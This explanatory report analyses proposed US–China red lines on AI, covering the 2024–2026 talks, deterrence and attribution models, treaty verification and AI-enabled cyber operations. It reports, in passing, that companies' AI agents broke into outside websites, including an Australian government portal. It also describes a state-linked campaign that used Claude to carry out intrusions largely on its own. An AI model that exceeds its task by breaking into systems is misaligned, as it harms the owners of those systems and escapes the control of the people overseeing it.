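# Possible US–China red lines on AI in cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft

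## The proposed red lines and the talks behind them

The United States and China held one round of official talks on the dangers of artificial intelligence in 2024 and resumed them in 2026. Analysts then began to ask which acts the two governments might agree to rule out. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst and honorary fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, thinks the talks could produce a standing way of managing crises, which Washington and Beijing could use to draw red lines in five areas: "AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft", and the use of AI by third parties or non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) quote this list in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, but think it goes further than the next phase of talks can.

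A red line is a stated limit on conduct. One government tells the other that it will treat a crossing as serious and respond to it. Confidence-building measures, such as regular meetings or advance notifications, are milder. They lower the risk that one side misreads the other, without restricting what either side builds or does.

Triolo's five red lines are headings, and each leaves much undefined. A line on AI-enabled cyber operations might forbid only attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals, or it might also forbid espionage. Biosecurity concerns the help a model could give to someone making a biological weapon. Autonomous military escalation would mean a machine widening or intensifying a fight without a human decision. Model theft means taking a company's AI model without permission, and the last item concerns AI in the hands of people whom neither government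 directs.

### The basic terms

Much of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without the company that made it.

Some companies release their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the models. These open-weight models are often loosely called open-source. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a July 2024 warning from the Biden administration that users can change such models without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep the original safeguards in place. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, by their account, and the Trump administration has encouraged American ones as well. This affects all the proposed red lines, because a company can cut off a customer's access to a model that runs on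 the company's computers but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents can do damage without being told to. The American company OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

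A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist organisation. "Third party" is a looser term that could include other countries or private companies.

Much of the thinking about possible red lines happens outside government. Unofficial talks between experts, which diplomats call Track II, often inform officials. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer argue that cooperation between technical experts on controlling AI risks is both possible and necessary.

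### From Geneva to Mythos

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department's envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry sent its department for North America and Oceania, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Chinese delegation soon turned the conversation to US export controls, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). No second round followed. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, analysts at the Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding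 on AI between the two countries.

The channel ended with the change of president. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Sullivan has a stake in this account, but ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* similarly describes an administration that in 2025 opposed restrictions on US AI companies.

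On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. Defenders can use knowledge of these flaws to repair them, but attackers can use it to break into systems first. Anthropic therefore gave access to selected organisations so that they could harden their systems. This scheme, called Project Glasswing, later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. MacCarthy and Schonander report that none of the participants was Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

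The announcement made the danger seem more immediate in Washington. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale, and a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) said that Chinese models would probably soon have comparable abilities. If so, restricting access to Mythos would only delay the threat. Days before Trump travelled to Beijing in May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel for discussing AI. In June Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Other countries were also alarmed. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that Singapore's cyber agency sent formal notices to every operator of critical information infrastructure.

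Beijing's change of mind is harder to document, because officials there said little in public. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society traced it in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments. In Lee's account, Beijing first treated Mythos as American hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. It then became concerned that American firms could build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms networks and logistics exposed. That concern gave Beijing a reason to talk about misuse and crisis communication, and Chinese firms a reason to catch up. A ChinaFile contributor describes Chinese security companies working to close the gap in finding and exploiting software flaws.

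Triolo went further in the DigiChina collection, suggesting that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of such models. Soon afterwards, on 9 June, Anthropic released a version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5. Three days later the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to both Fable 5 and the stronger Mythos 5. The government has since lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limits Mythos 5 to approved American users. By July, Triolo was calling Chinese access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

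### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May, and the two governments described the result differently. Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from obtaining AI models. Five days after the meeting, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo talks about developing AI and improving its governance but does not mention non-state actors. The US government issued no matching statement.

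The first session took place on the weekend of 19–20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in the United States for trade talks. The American side proposed that the countries notify each other of certain AI incidents that involve national security, and Bessent called the weekend "very successful", according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the session the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. That description leaves out the Geneva talks and places the AI talks within a trade negotiation, under officials who mainly handle tariffs.

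Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House posted its list of outcomes, and Beijing issued its own the next day.

### How the two September texts differ

The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese text is a list of eight points that the state broadcaster CCTV News published as *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) ("China and the US reach an eight-point consensus"). The two match closely in substance on AI. Both provide for a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and contain an agreement to set up a communication channel for incidents.

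The American and Chinese texts use different names for the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the American text refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". Trump said he wanted the change because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese text uses the ordinary term for artificial intelligence throughout and mentions no agreement on terminology. When reporters asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes that this reply does not confirm Trump's account.

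The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the Chinese text gives the date as November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted the American phrase as probably referring to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month. If so, a conversation between the presidents would fulfil the promise, rather than requiring a separate session of officials.

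Neither government's AI passage contains a red line or mentions cyber attacks, biological weapons or stolen models. Neither defines "incident", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The Chinese text adds, outside its eight points, that the two militaries will soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, but it does not link the memorandum to AI.

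After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and estimated the American lead at a year or more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "I'm not looking to open it up."

### November and after

Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to share best practices for keeping human judgment in command. He also wanted each government to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel.

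Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported more generally that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent, an American official, is therefore the only source for the military commitment. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts.

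One Taiwanese newspaper, UDN, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China–US AI dialogue begins") that a further round of the dialogue was officially confirmed for 27 November, and that both teams were already working on the agenda and the list of participants. As of early December, there is no public report that the round took place. It may have been held privately or postponed, or the newspaper may have had the wrong date. The leaders' next chance to talk is the G20 summit at Trump's Doral resort in Miami, due on 14–15 December. Both confirmed in September that they would meet there, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

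### How far the talks are meant to go

Triolo's list falls between two other views of what such a dialogue is for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander would have technical experts from both governments meet often to compare how they test models and reduce risks, with each side acting for its own reasons rather than in return for concessions. Red lines might come later, once steady contact has restored some trust.

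Their model is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that each government already thought it wise to keep humans in charge, and that only the timing and setting of the announcement were left to negotiate. The example supports Triolo more than they acknowledge. If two rivals can each declare the same restraint without trading anything for it, they could in principle do so for attacks on hospitals or help with biological weapons. But the Lima statement included nothing about how either side would respond to a breach, and spelling that out is a large part of what makes a limit a red line.

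Official statements so far are closer to MacCarthy and Schonander's position. Bessent has talked about best practices and warnings, and Trump has ruled out slowing down, which leaves little room for McGuire's version. The Asia Society's analysts expect the process to take at least one to two years and say it might begin with narrow confidence-building measures on cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. Those are the first two subjects on Triolo's list, though the measures would be milder than he proposed.

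| Standing in early December 2026 | Matter | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed in writing | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments, in their September texts |
| Agreed in writing | A channel for AI incidents, with no public starting date | Both governments, in their September texts |
| Agreed in writing | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi, in Lima in 2024 |
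| Reported by one side | A protocol to keep models from non-state actors | Bessent, after the Beijing summit |
| Reported by one side | "Super intelligence" as the shared term | The White House; Beijing "respects" the wording |
| Reported by one side | No autonomous AI in major military actions | Bessent, after the Shenzhen meeting |
| Only proposed | Regular exchange of methods for testing models | MacCarthy and Schonander; Bessent expects it to happen |
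| Only proposed | Red lines in the five areas | Triolo |

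## What makes a red line hold between rivals

Governments usually draw red lines as threats. Barack Obama threatened to retaliate if Syria used chemical weapons in its civil war. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a chart at the United Nations to mark how far Iran could go in enriching uranium. In each case, one government set the limit by itself. *Crossing the Red Line*, an article on the international law of such threats, discusses both cases.

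The red lines Triolo has in mind would apply to both countries. Unlike a norm, which is a shared expectation about proper behaviour, a red line comes with a promised response if it is crossed. Breaking a norm brings disapproval, but nobody has promised to respond.

Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* was written jointly by American and Chinese members of a Track II dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In it, Colin Kahl, an American participant, suggests a confidence-building measure under which the two militaries would notify each other before exercises with drone swarms. The measure would not limit how many drones either side could own. An arms-control limit, by contrast, caps or bans weapons, usually through a treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of New START, which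 limited American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026.

These categories overlap in practice. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the same dialogue, wants the major powers to put certain military uses of AI off limits and thinks such limits could work much like taboos. Such a limit would be a norm until a government said how it would respond to a breach.

Writers on AI safety often use "red lines" in other senses. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues, applies the term mainly to the behaviour of AI systems, which must not, for example, copy themselves without permission or break into computers. Regulators would enforce such rules on companies. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the term for thresholds at which a system's abilities or tendencies deserve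 more concern, which are closer to warnings than prohibitions. Xiao Qian, another Chinese member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, uses it for subjects too sensitive for the two countries to cooperate on. An American and a Chinese official could therefore both support red lines without agreeing on what the term means.

### Conduct and capability

A red line can limit conduct, such as attacking hospitals, or capability, such as building or releasing a model that can plan such an attack. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written before the Beijing summit, proposes one of each. On conduct, the United States would reaffirm its red lines against Chinese targeting of civilian infrastructure and promise the same restraint itself. On capability, a new model that crossed a defined threshold would trigger a pause to let defenders catch up.

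Governments can accept the conduct limit more easily because they give up little. A country with no plans to attack hospitals can say so while its companies keep improving their models, and no foreign inspector has to enter a data centre. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* recounts a similar pattern at the Hague peace conferences. In 1899 delegates adopted declarations against dropping explosives from balloons and using projectiles to spread poison gas. In 1907 they tried but failed to limit the size of navies. Governments did not always keep the limits they accepted, however, and armies on both sides used gas in the First World War.

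Breaches of a conduct limit are also easier to notice. Hospital staff know when their computers stop working, whereas a company or a military could train a forbidden model without anyone outside finding out.

Even when outsiders can see a capability, they may disagree about what it means. Governments have argued about nuclear programmes for decades, yet researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment found in 2017 that a nuclear weapons programme still had no clear, internationally accepted definition. Altman and Miller point out that a government trying to stop another from getting the bomb can draw its line at enriching uranium, testing a device or building a weapon. Each choice leaves the other state some way to advance while limiting its punishment. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to prevent an Iranian bomb put too much emphasis on setting such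 a line.

AI abilities are harder to define and measure than uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Russell and colleagues concede that a ban on "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is difficult to define, because the same answer may be useless to a novice and valuable to a chemist. On compliance, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concludes that developers probably cannot show that today's language models will stay within a given line. Researchers often cannot trace why a model gives a particular output, and users keep finding prompts that get around its safeguards. A government therefore could not reliably guarantee that its companies' models would never cross a line.

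Kahl also describes a "double-distinguishability problem". The same hacking software may sit in military and civilian networks, and a drone that uses AI looks much like one that does not. Inspectors could tell the difference only by looking closely enough to expose military secrets.

Capability limits are still worth wanting because a conduct limit comes into play only after someone has done the harm, and for an engineered disease that could be far too late. A promise between Washington and Beijing also doesn't restrain a criminal who has downloaded an open-weight model. Restricting the model itself would at least make an attack harder for that person.

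### The parts of a workable line

Kohatsu (2022), in *Assessing Red Lines in the US-China-Taiwan Trilateral Relationship*, finds little agreement among scholars on what a red line is. In her account, a red line consists of a threshold, a demand, a threat and a justification, and she suggests that its strength depends heavily on having all four. Lines on AI also need a way to detect a breach and a way to attribute it, meaning to establish who carried it out and on whose orders. Both are harder for an intrusion into a computer network than for an invasion fleet, which is visible and flies a flag.

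If the two governments agreed not to use AI to disrupt hospitals, they would first have to define disruption. Switching off equipment would surely count, but they might disagree about copying patient records, a form of spying that doesn't interrupt treatment. They would also need a threshold, so that an hour-long fault in one clinic's booking system did not cause an international crisis. *AI governance through global red lines* recommends starting with definitely acceptable and definitely unacceptable behaviour, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them.

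Rivals exploit the grey area around a red line. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, collected every case since 1918 in which a state seized territory. Two-thirds targeted places whose status was unclear, such as islands between two countries or ambiguous stretches of border, and these seizures were less likely to start a war. The strategist Thomas Schelling used the term "salami tactics" for taking a little at a time, with each step too small to trigger the promised response. War on the Rocks cites North Korea's limited attacks on the South as an example. A cyber unit could do the same by mapping a hospital's network, disabling a system nobody urgently needs, and waiting to see what happens.

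Detection would rely on hospitals reporting disruptions and someone comparing the reports. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) argues that monitoring incidents supplies the evidence for both refining and enforcing red lines. The US–China incident channel could help once the two governments define an incident.

The threatened response can be less precise than the demand. A government might threaten only serious consequences and keep its options open, but it has to be willing to act. Altman and Powers (2022) warned in *When Redlines Fail*, as Russian troops were massing near Ukraine, that an adversary can ignore a red line. A government that then does nothing makes its next threat less believable. In *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, Acton (2009) considered enforcement the main weakness of the nuclear non-proliferation system. He saw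 room for progress because punishing violators places no extra burden on states that keep the rules.

Finally, both sides need a reason to want the red line. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed past attempts to ban or regulate weapons and concluded that success depends partly on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness. By this measure, a red line against attacking hospitals in peacetime is more promising than one against espionage. Attacking hospitals brings little military advantage and causes widespread revulsion, and both countries have thousands of hospitals to protect. Both governments value espionage highly, and few people find it horrifying.

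### When cheating pays

A simple inequality connects most of these parts. A government that cares only about its own interests will comply when

G < p(C + V)

A government does worse by cheating on a red line than by complying only when p(C + V) > G, where G is what it gains from cheating, p is the chance of being caught and correctly blamed, C is the harm from the other side's response, and V is the value of keeping the arrangement. A government that complies keeps V. One that cheats also gains G, but with probability p it suffers C and loses V, so its expected result is G + V − p(C + V).

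If G = 10, C = 25 and V = 15 (invented figures), a state that is caught cheating loses 40. It can expect to lose by cheating once p exceeds 10/40, or 0.25, so the line may hold even if the victim misses most breaches.

Some changes to these figures make a red line more fragile. If neither government values the arrangement, V is zero and p must exceed 0.4. If the cheating government expects a response only half the time, the expected value of C falls to 12.5, and p must exceed about 0.36 even if the arrangement always ends on discovery. If G is larger than 40, even certain detection will not deter cheating. This last case is a worry for capability limits. A government might believe that a secret advance in AI would settle its rivalry with the other for good, which would make G enormous, whereas few officials could believe that about disrupting a hospital.

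Sometimes a response comes quickly enough to cancel the gain. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models this for an alliance facing an attacker. The attacker goes ahead only if the chance of a response is below B/(B + C), where B is the benefit of a successful attack. In the invented example, if discovery also wiped out the gain, the threshold for p would fall from 0.25 to 10/50, or 0.2.

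Wrongful blame also weakens a red line, because a government gains less by complying if it may be punished anyway. If an innocent government is accused and punished with probability q, the condition becomes G < (p − q)(C + V). With q at 0.1, p in the example must exceed 0.35. A government that responds to every suspicious event may therefore give its rival less reason to comply.

Gan (2026) derives a threshold of the same form in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's study of a mutual pause in developing frontier AI. In Gan's example, each country gets a value of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other does not answer, and 1.0 from an open race. Gan chose these values for illustration, not as estimates. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 if it goes undetected, and getting caught reduces the cheater's value by 2.2, so the required detection rate is about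 32% (0.7 divided by 2.2). At that rate, a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about 68% of the time. Those odds might be acceptable for a cyber intrusion, but they would be alarming if the secret advance could itself be a catastrophe.

### Working out whom to blame

The p in the inequality includes blaming the right party, which may be harder than detecting the violation. Suppose an intruder disrupts an American hospital, and investigators find traces of a Chinese open-weight model. They might wrongly blame Beijing. The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability with new evidence, to an invented case.

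| Explanation | Probability before the evidence | Chance of finding such traces if true | Product | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state ordered the intrusion | 20% | 0.9 | 0.18 | 29% |
| A non-state group did it | 50% | 0.6 | 0.30 | 48% |
| An AI agent malfunctioned | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 24% |

The products add up to 0.63, and dividing each by that total gives the rounded figures in the last column. The state-ordered explanation rises only from 20% to about 29%. A criminal group remains the most likely culprit. Anyone can download the model, so investigators would often find its traces whichever explanation was true.

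Evidence that is rare under the other explanations shifts the probabilities much more. The investigators might also trace the commands to a server that a Chinese military unit has used before. If the chance of finding this is 0.5 under a state order, 0.05 under an attack by a non-state group and 0.02 under an agent malfunction, the probability of a state order rises from 29% to 83%. This assumes that the two clues are independent of each other and that nobody planted them. A group that wanted to start a quarrel between Washington and Beijing might deliberately pick a Chinese model and try to route its attack through such a server.

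The investigators' level of certainty is distinct from p but affects it. If Washington would respond only when it was at least 80% certain, the model traces alone would never lead to a response. A Chinese official considering an attack would then care about how often such operations leave stronger evidence, and that rate might be well below the 25% that the earlier example requires.

### R Street's case against binding limits

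The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes any formal agreement of this kind. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the Beijing summit, supports talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels but opposes binding commitments, arguing that they would hold back whichever side honoured them. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

A red line first needs a measurable limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships by tonnage, and R Street says that AI has no equivalent measure. The number of parameters (weights) in a model is a poor guide to what the model can do, but governments could count chips instead. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes agreements that set a threshold for computing power and track the specialised chips needed to exceed it.

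Chips are an imperfect substitute for tonnage, though. A limit on chips restricts how much computation a country can perform, but better methods let its researchers do more with the same amount. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed around half of these innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

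R Street's next premise is that nobody can tell a compliant research programme from one that breaks the rules. Scher's figures support this for early-stage research. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a country trying to reach the frontier would eventually have to run bigger tests, which are easier to detect. The premise mostly does not apply to limits on conduct, such as a ban on shutting down a hospital's computers, because an attack like that does not look like ordinary work. Investigators would still have to rule out an accident and find the culprit.

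R Street concludes from these premises that the honest party loses. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, gives a further reason: American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while Communist Party members would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. This argument has some merit. A secret American programme would have to get past whistleblowers, journalists and judges, so p is probably higher for the United States than for China. But how much the honest party loses depends on what it gave up. The United States could lose its lead if it paused its research and China did not. If it only refrained from attacking hospitals, it would keep all its models and cyber capabilities, and could respond if China attacked American hospitals.

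### The naval and biological treaties

R Street supports its argument with two historical cases, one of which is the Washington Naval Treaty between the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. By R Street's account, the treaty appeared to work for about a decade. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building warships without limits, while the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty.

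This case fits R Street's argument poorly. R Street blames the failure partly on the difficulty of verification, but the naval treaty had the countable unit that R Street says AI lacks. Japan also withdrew openly, so the other parties knew without needing inspections. In the inequality, p was already close to 1, and Japan had decided that building more ships was worth more than the treaty and whatever the others might do in response. R Street also does not show that the honest parties lost, because it does not compare the outcome with a world without the treaty, in which Japan could have built freely from 1922.

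The case shows a risk of limiting capabilities. Warships take years to build, so a navy that has held back cannot catch up quickly when a rival leaves the agreement. A pause in AI development could create the same problem. A limit on conduct avoids it, because the party that complied has no lost capability to rebuild.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports R Street's position much better. The Soviet Union signed it and immediately began a secret programme that became one of the largest in history. South Africa and Iraq also turned out to have developed biological weapons. The convention banned a capability that states could easily hide, and it had no inspectors.

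The biological treaty got almost no monitoring, partly for technical reasons. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and later negotiations over inspections also failed because of disputes about commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. The article draws on *Dual Use Deception*, in which Vaynman and Volpe argue that states need more monitoring when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The treaty's need for monitoring was great and went largely unmet, so it shows what happens without inspection but offers little evidence of how well inspection might have worked.

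It is also doubtful that complying with the treaty was a sacrifice for the United States. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years earlier, so the treaty did not force the country to give them up.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a useful comparison because chemical plants, like AI, have civilian uses. It banned the production and possession of chemical weapons and created an organisation with what the Hoover Institution calls "intrusive verification powers". Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever demanded one. Governments can evidently agree to intrusive inspection, even of a technology with many civilian uses, but they may be reluctant to use the most confrontational inspection powers.

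### Could anyone verify a commitment on AI?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues for verification on the grounds that neither government will hold back if it suspects the other is racing ahead. It adds that rivals have cooperated before when they faced the same extreme dangers. Most research since then has focused on chips and data centres because they are the most visible part of AI development.

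*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year to check whether chips remain where their export licence allows, whether the buyer is legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. The methods are designed for American export controls, but the paper suggests that they could later help monitor international agreements. China would probably see an important difference between these two uses, since the export controls exist to limit its access to chips.

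More ambitious schemes would build the checks into the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds this feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". It also warns that time is limited, because the approach relies on only a few manufacturers making the world's advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for technical methods that do not exist yet. The US and China would then have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres, which is hard to picture at present.

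Governments can also gather evidence without inspecting chips. Scher's catalogue of 28 possible mechanisms includes whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors inside AI companies and ordinary intelligence work. The United States already rewards people who report financial fraud with 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and Scher suggests similar rewards for AI whistleblowers, perhaps with asylum for their families. Perhaps a few tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI, so monitoring them is conceivable. Monitoring them will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because a model is easy to copy and harder to find than a person.

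Even good monitoring might not keep a capability agreement stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers what happens if a country suddenly abandons an agreement that relies only on verification. The other side would find out, but monitoring alone would not stop the country from leaving. If monitoring worked almost in real time, that country might have only hours to gain a decisive advantage, which would make leaving less tempting.

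Gan identifies a problem that develops more slowly. Data centres keep growing during a pause in AI research, so a country that starts cheating late has more computing power and catches up faster. In Gan's example, the trailing country starts six months behind and computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme launched at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader, but one launched two years later would need less than six. Monitors would have to find the later programme sooner, which costs more. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating, and the agreement ends. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. The agreement is shorter when the rivals are more evenly matched. These figures depend on payoffs Gan invented, but the problem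 would affect any long pause that let computing power keep growing.

To enforce a promise not to attack hospitals, the two governments need a good record of what happened at the hospital and a reliable way to work out who was responsible. Tools for tracking chips do little to provide either, but neither government has to count the other's chips or read its code. The victim also doesn't have to catch the attacker before a technological lead disappears, and sanctions imposed six months later can still hurt.

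## AI-enabled cyber operations

Attacks on hospitals are the easiest case for a red line. The category on Triolo's list, "AI-enabled cyber operations", is much broader and includes spying that both countries do constantly. Officials still have reason to start with cyber operations. Ryan Hass, a former White House official and member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the issues "most animating" the two sides in July were AI's power to amplify cyber threats and the danger to critical infrastructure.

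### Four kinds of operation

Espionage copies information and leaves the victim's computers running. The Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon got so deep into American telephone networks that two years later the US government still cannot say with confidence that it has removed the hackers, according to *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

Pre-positioning means getting into a network in peacetime and staying there, without damaging anything, so that sabotage is possible later. American officials accuse another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, of doing this.

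A disruptive attack stops or damages something. Stuxnet, malicious software that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant in the late 2000s.

An AI agent might also launch an attack that no human ordered. It could malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control. Companies' agents have already broken into outside websites by accident.

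Cyber operations usually begin with an intrusion into a network. A hacker looking for documents at a water company may also find the pump controls, and could then either spy or sabotage. If the company's security staff notice the intrusion, they have to guess which the hacker intended.

In her paper for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Sisson sorts the government uses of military AI that could start a crisis into intentional disruption, intentional destruction, and accidental or unauthorised versions of each. Disruption includes corrupting a system's data or flooding it with traffic. Kahl suggested the two governments agree on definitions for all these categories. The list doesn't include spying or covert access, so the scheme applies only once something has stopped working properly.

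### What AI has added so far

In November 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign it had detected that September. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 companies, agencies and institutions. QOSHE's *America's Endangered AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the campaign as "the first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention".

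Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per intrusion. The operators chose the targets and got into a small number of them. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

Anthropic could observe the operation unusually closely because the attackers were using a model on its servers. Its logs are strong evidence of what the model did but weaker evidence of who was giving the orders, and the company published little of the basis for its attribution. A group running an open-weight model on its own machines would leave no such logs with any company.

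In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Tianjiao Jiang (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai takes Anthropic's report as proof that traditional defences are "completely inadequate" against AI agents. Jiang doesn't mention that Anthropic blamed a Chinese group for the campaign. The conclusion is too strong, because the campaign failed against most of its targets, but models have improved a great deal since then.

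The price of an attack matters for a red line as much as the skill it requires. If, hypothetically, each attempt by an AI agent cost $200, a successful criminal gang could afford the $200,000 needed for a thousand attempts. Investigators have often treated a sophisticated intrusion as a sign that a government was behind it. If anyone with a capable model could carry one out, sophistication would be much weaker evidence of who was responsible.

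Nobody has yet seen what a sabotage campaign by AI agents would do to a country's infrastructure, so planners rely on games. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, from July 2026, two teams placed tokens on ten parts of the American transport system. Five were traditional targets, such as ports and freight rail, and five belonged to the AI layer now being added to them, such as sensors that an attacker could deceive. A team won a move on any part where it had three more tokens than its opponent. The American team spread its defences out, while the team playing China concentrated on the West Coast ports and closed or slowed them for roughly three to five days. Trains and aircraft kept moving. The game's designers decided how much damage a token did, so the game can't predict how long a real outage would last. It does illustrate how an attacker benefits from concentrating on one place while the defender has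 to cover all of them.

### Why spying would stay outside the line

A promise not to use AI for espionage would fail nearly every test in the previous section. Each government wants to know what the other's forces and leaders are doing, and hacking is a convenient way to find out. A 2021 report by American and Chinese experts, quoted in the South China Morning Post, describes such operations as "relatively inexpensive, nonlethal, often effective, and not clearly illegal". They also tend to provoke the victim less than human spies do. Obama and Xi's 2015 pledge against hacking for commercial gain did not cover ordinary state espionage.

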